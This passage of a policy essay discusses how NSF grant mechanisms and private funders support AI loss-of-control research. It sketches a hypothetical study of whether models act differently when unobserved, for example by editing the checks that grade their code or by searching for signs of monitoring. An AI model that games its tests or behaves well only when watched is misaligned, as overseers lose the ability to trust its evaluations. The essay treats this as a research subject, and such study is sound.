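Some researchers may also be working on loss of control without saying so. Abstracts are public, and "reliability" attracts less attention than "catastrophe". The abstract for the Massachusetts project opens with models that fail to follow instructions and cars that behave unexpectedly, although the same research could help with far more capable systems. Researchers also have political reasons to be careful, since NSF cancelled grants on misinformation in 2025 and an abstract about AI "deception" could look similar to someone scanning for keywords. Senior officials probably have to approve each EAGER, which is another reason for caution. However, researchers do not seem to avoid the word "alignment", so this explains the lack of awards on loss of control better than it would explain a lack of alignment research generally.

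Other funders are probably a bigger part of the explanation, because they explicitly request this work and often give larger grants. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* lists loss of control among the risks that could endanger civilisation, and offers funding for research on making AI systems controllable. The foundation gave $820,000 to Shi Feng's laboratory to study when models learn to mislead their human supervisors, and $680,000 to a collaborator at Harvard, according to George Washington University's *New Research Aims to Curb Deception in AI Systems*. The grant to Feng's laboratory alone is more than twice the EAGER limit. Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropy, also supports this work, and its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists oversight of AI systems with superhuman abilities as a topic.

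Private money can also serve the purpose of an EAGER. In 2023 Open Philanthropy paid $116,072 for a postdoctoral researcher, Sam Marks, to study interpretability at Northeastern University. It later gave the same laboratory almost $1.1 million over two years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. EAGER is supposed to make this kind of step from a small grant to a large one possible. NSF's $9 million for the Deep Inference Fabric also went to Northeastern. A researcher who can get private support has little reason to spend weeks persuading a program officer that the idea fits no existing program.

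But philanthropists can change their priorities, and researchers in a field that depends on a few of them will tend to study what those funders find interesting. NSF could give researchers who disagree with those funders another source of funding.

A themed EAGER call on loss of control would help show which explanation is right. If few outlines arrived, researchers were probably content with other funders or did not want NSF's money. If many arrived but officers invited few proposals, NSF would need better-informed officers or better ideas, and a few outside experts could read the outlines to judge which. If NSF funded 15 good projects, as it hoped to in 2019, the main problem was probably that nobody had asked for such proposals. At the current limit, 15 awards would cost at most $6 million.

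### One project, three routes

Suppose a computer scientist wants to know whether AI models behave differently when they think nobody is observing them. If they do, safety tests could be misleading, because a model might follow the rules during a test and break them later.

The researcher gives a model programming tasks with a forbidden shortcut, such as editing the checks that decide whether its code works. The researcher tells the model either that a person will read the record of its work or that nobody will. The researcher also tells it either that the task is a test or that it is real. Varying both matters because a model that cheats in an unobserved test may have learned only that cheating in tests is harmless.

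If the model takes the shortcut in 5% of observed runs and 10% of unobserved ones, the researcher would need about 435 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. All four combinations would take about 1,740 runs per model, which is affordable for short tasks. A harder problem is that the model may be reacting to the wording of the instructions. The researcher therefore plans to look for a pattern of activity inside the model that tracks whether it is being observed, then suppress that pattern without changing the instructions. If the model starts cheating more, the pattern probably affects its behaviour. This is the riskiest part of the project, because there may be no such pattern, or suppressing it may damage the model in other ways.

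EAGER suits this project best. The researcher has to persuade only one program officer, perhaps in Robust Intelligence, to invite a proposal. An EAGER can also fund a test of whether the pattern exists, while a review panel might object that nobody has shown that it does. The award would cover a postdoc and some computing, and the Deep Inference Fabric could reduce the computing bill if it offers suitable models.

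The officer could still refuse because the part of the experiment that only changes the instructions may not be new. Schmidt Sciences lists a project called "Investigating Hawthorne Effects in Large Reasoning Models". (The Hawthorne effect is the tendency of people to act differently when they know someone is studying them.) The researcher should therefore build the proposal around suppressing the pattern. The officer might also say that the project belongs in the ordinary Robust Intelligence competition, which already funds alignment, or that it only collects preliminary data for a larger grant. The researcher can best answer both objections by saying that the experiment will settle whether the method works, which an ordinary panel would want to know before paying for a larger project.

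Even if the officer agrees, the project could stall at the senior sign-off. "Do AI models cheat when nobody is watching?" should help because it is easy to explain to an official.

**RAISE** would pay for a larger team, but the experiment would not currently qualify because it involves only computer science. The researcher could add a psychologist who studies how people respond to being watched. This might improve the project, because psychologists have long designed experiments whose purpose the subjects can't guess, and researchers face the same problem with a model that can detect a test.

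The two would then need support from a second program officer, probably in the social sciences. That officer might reasonably ask what psychology would learn from a computer program. If the researchers had no good answer, the officer could conclude that they had added the psychologist to get the money. The models they tested in the first year would also be out of date well before the five years ended. RAISE would make more sense for a general theory of how to test systems that can recognise tests.

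**An Ideas Lab** is open to this researcher only if NSF announces one on a related topic, such as the oversight of AI agents. Even then, the researcher might have to set this experiment aside, as participants in the 2016 lab had to do with their own ideas.

An Ideas Lab could still help with the wider problem. A security specialist might point out that real agents can look on their own for signs of monitoring, and an auditing expert might know how inspectors prevent companies from preparing for a visit. Mentors could raise the problem of wording on the first day, before anyone had designed an experiment around it. But the researcher might go home with a different project, or lose control of this one to a more forceful participant.

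The wait for a grant, which lasted ten months after the 2016 lab, would also be a problem, because AI companies might by then have replaced the models that the team had planned to study. The new models might be better at recognising when they are being tested.
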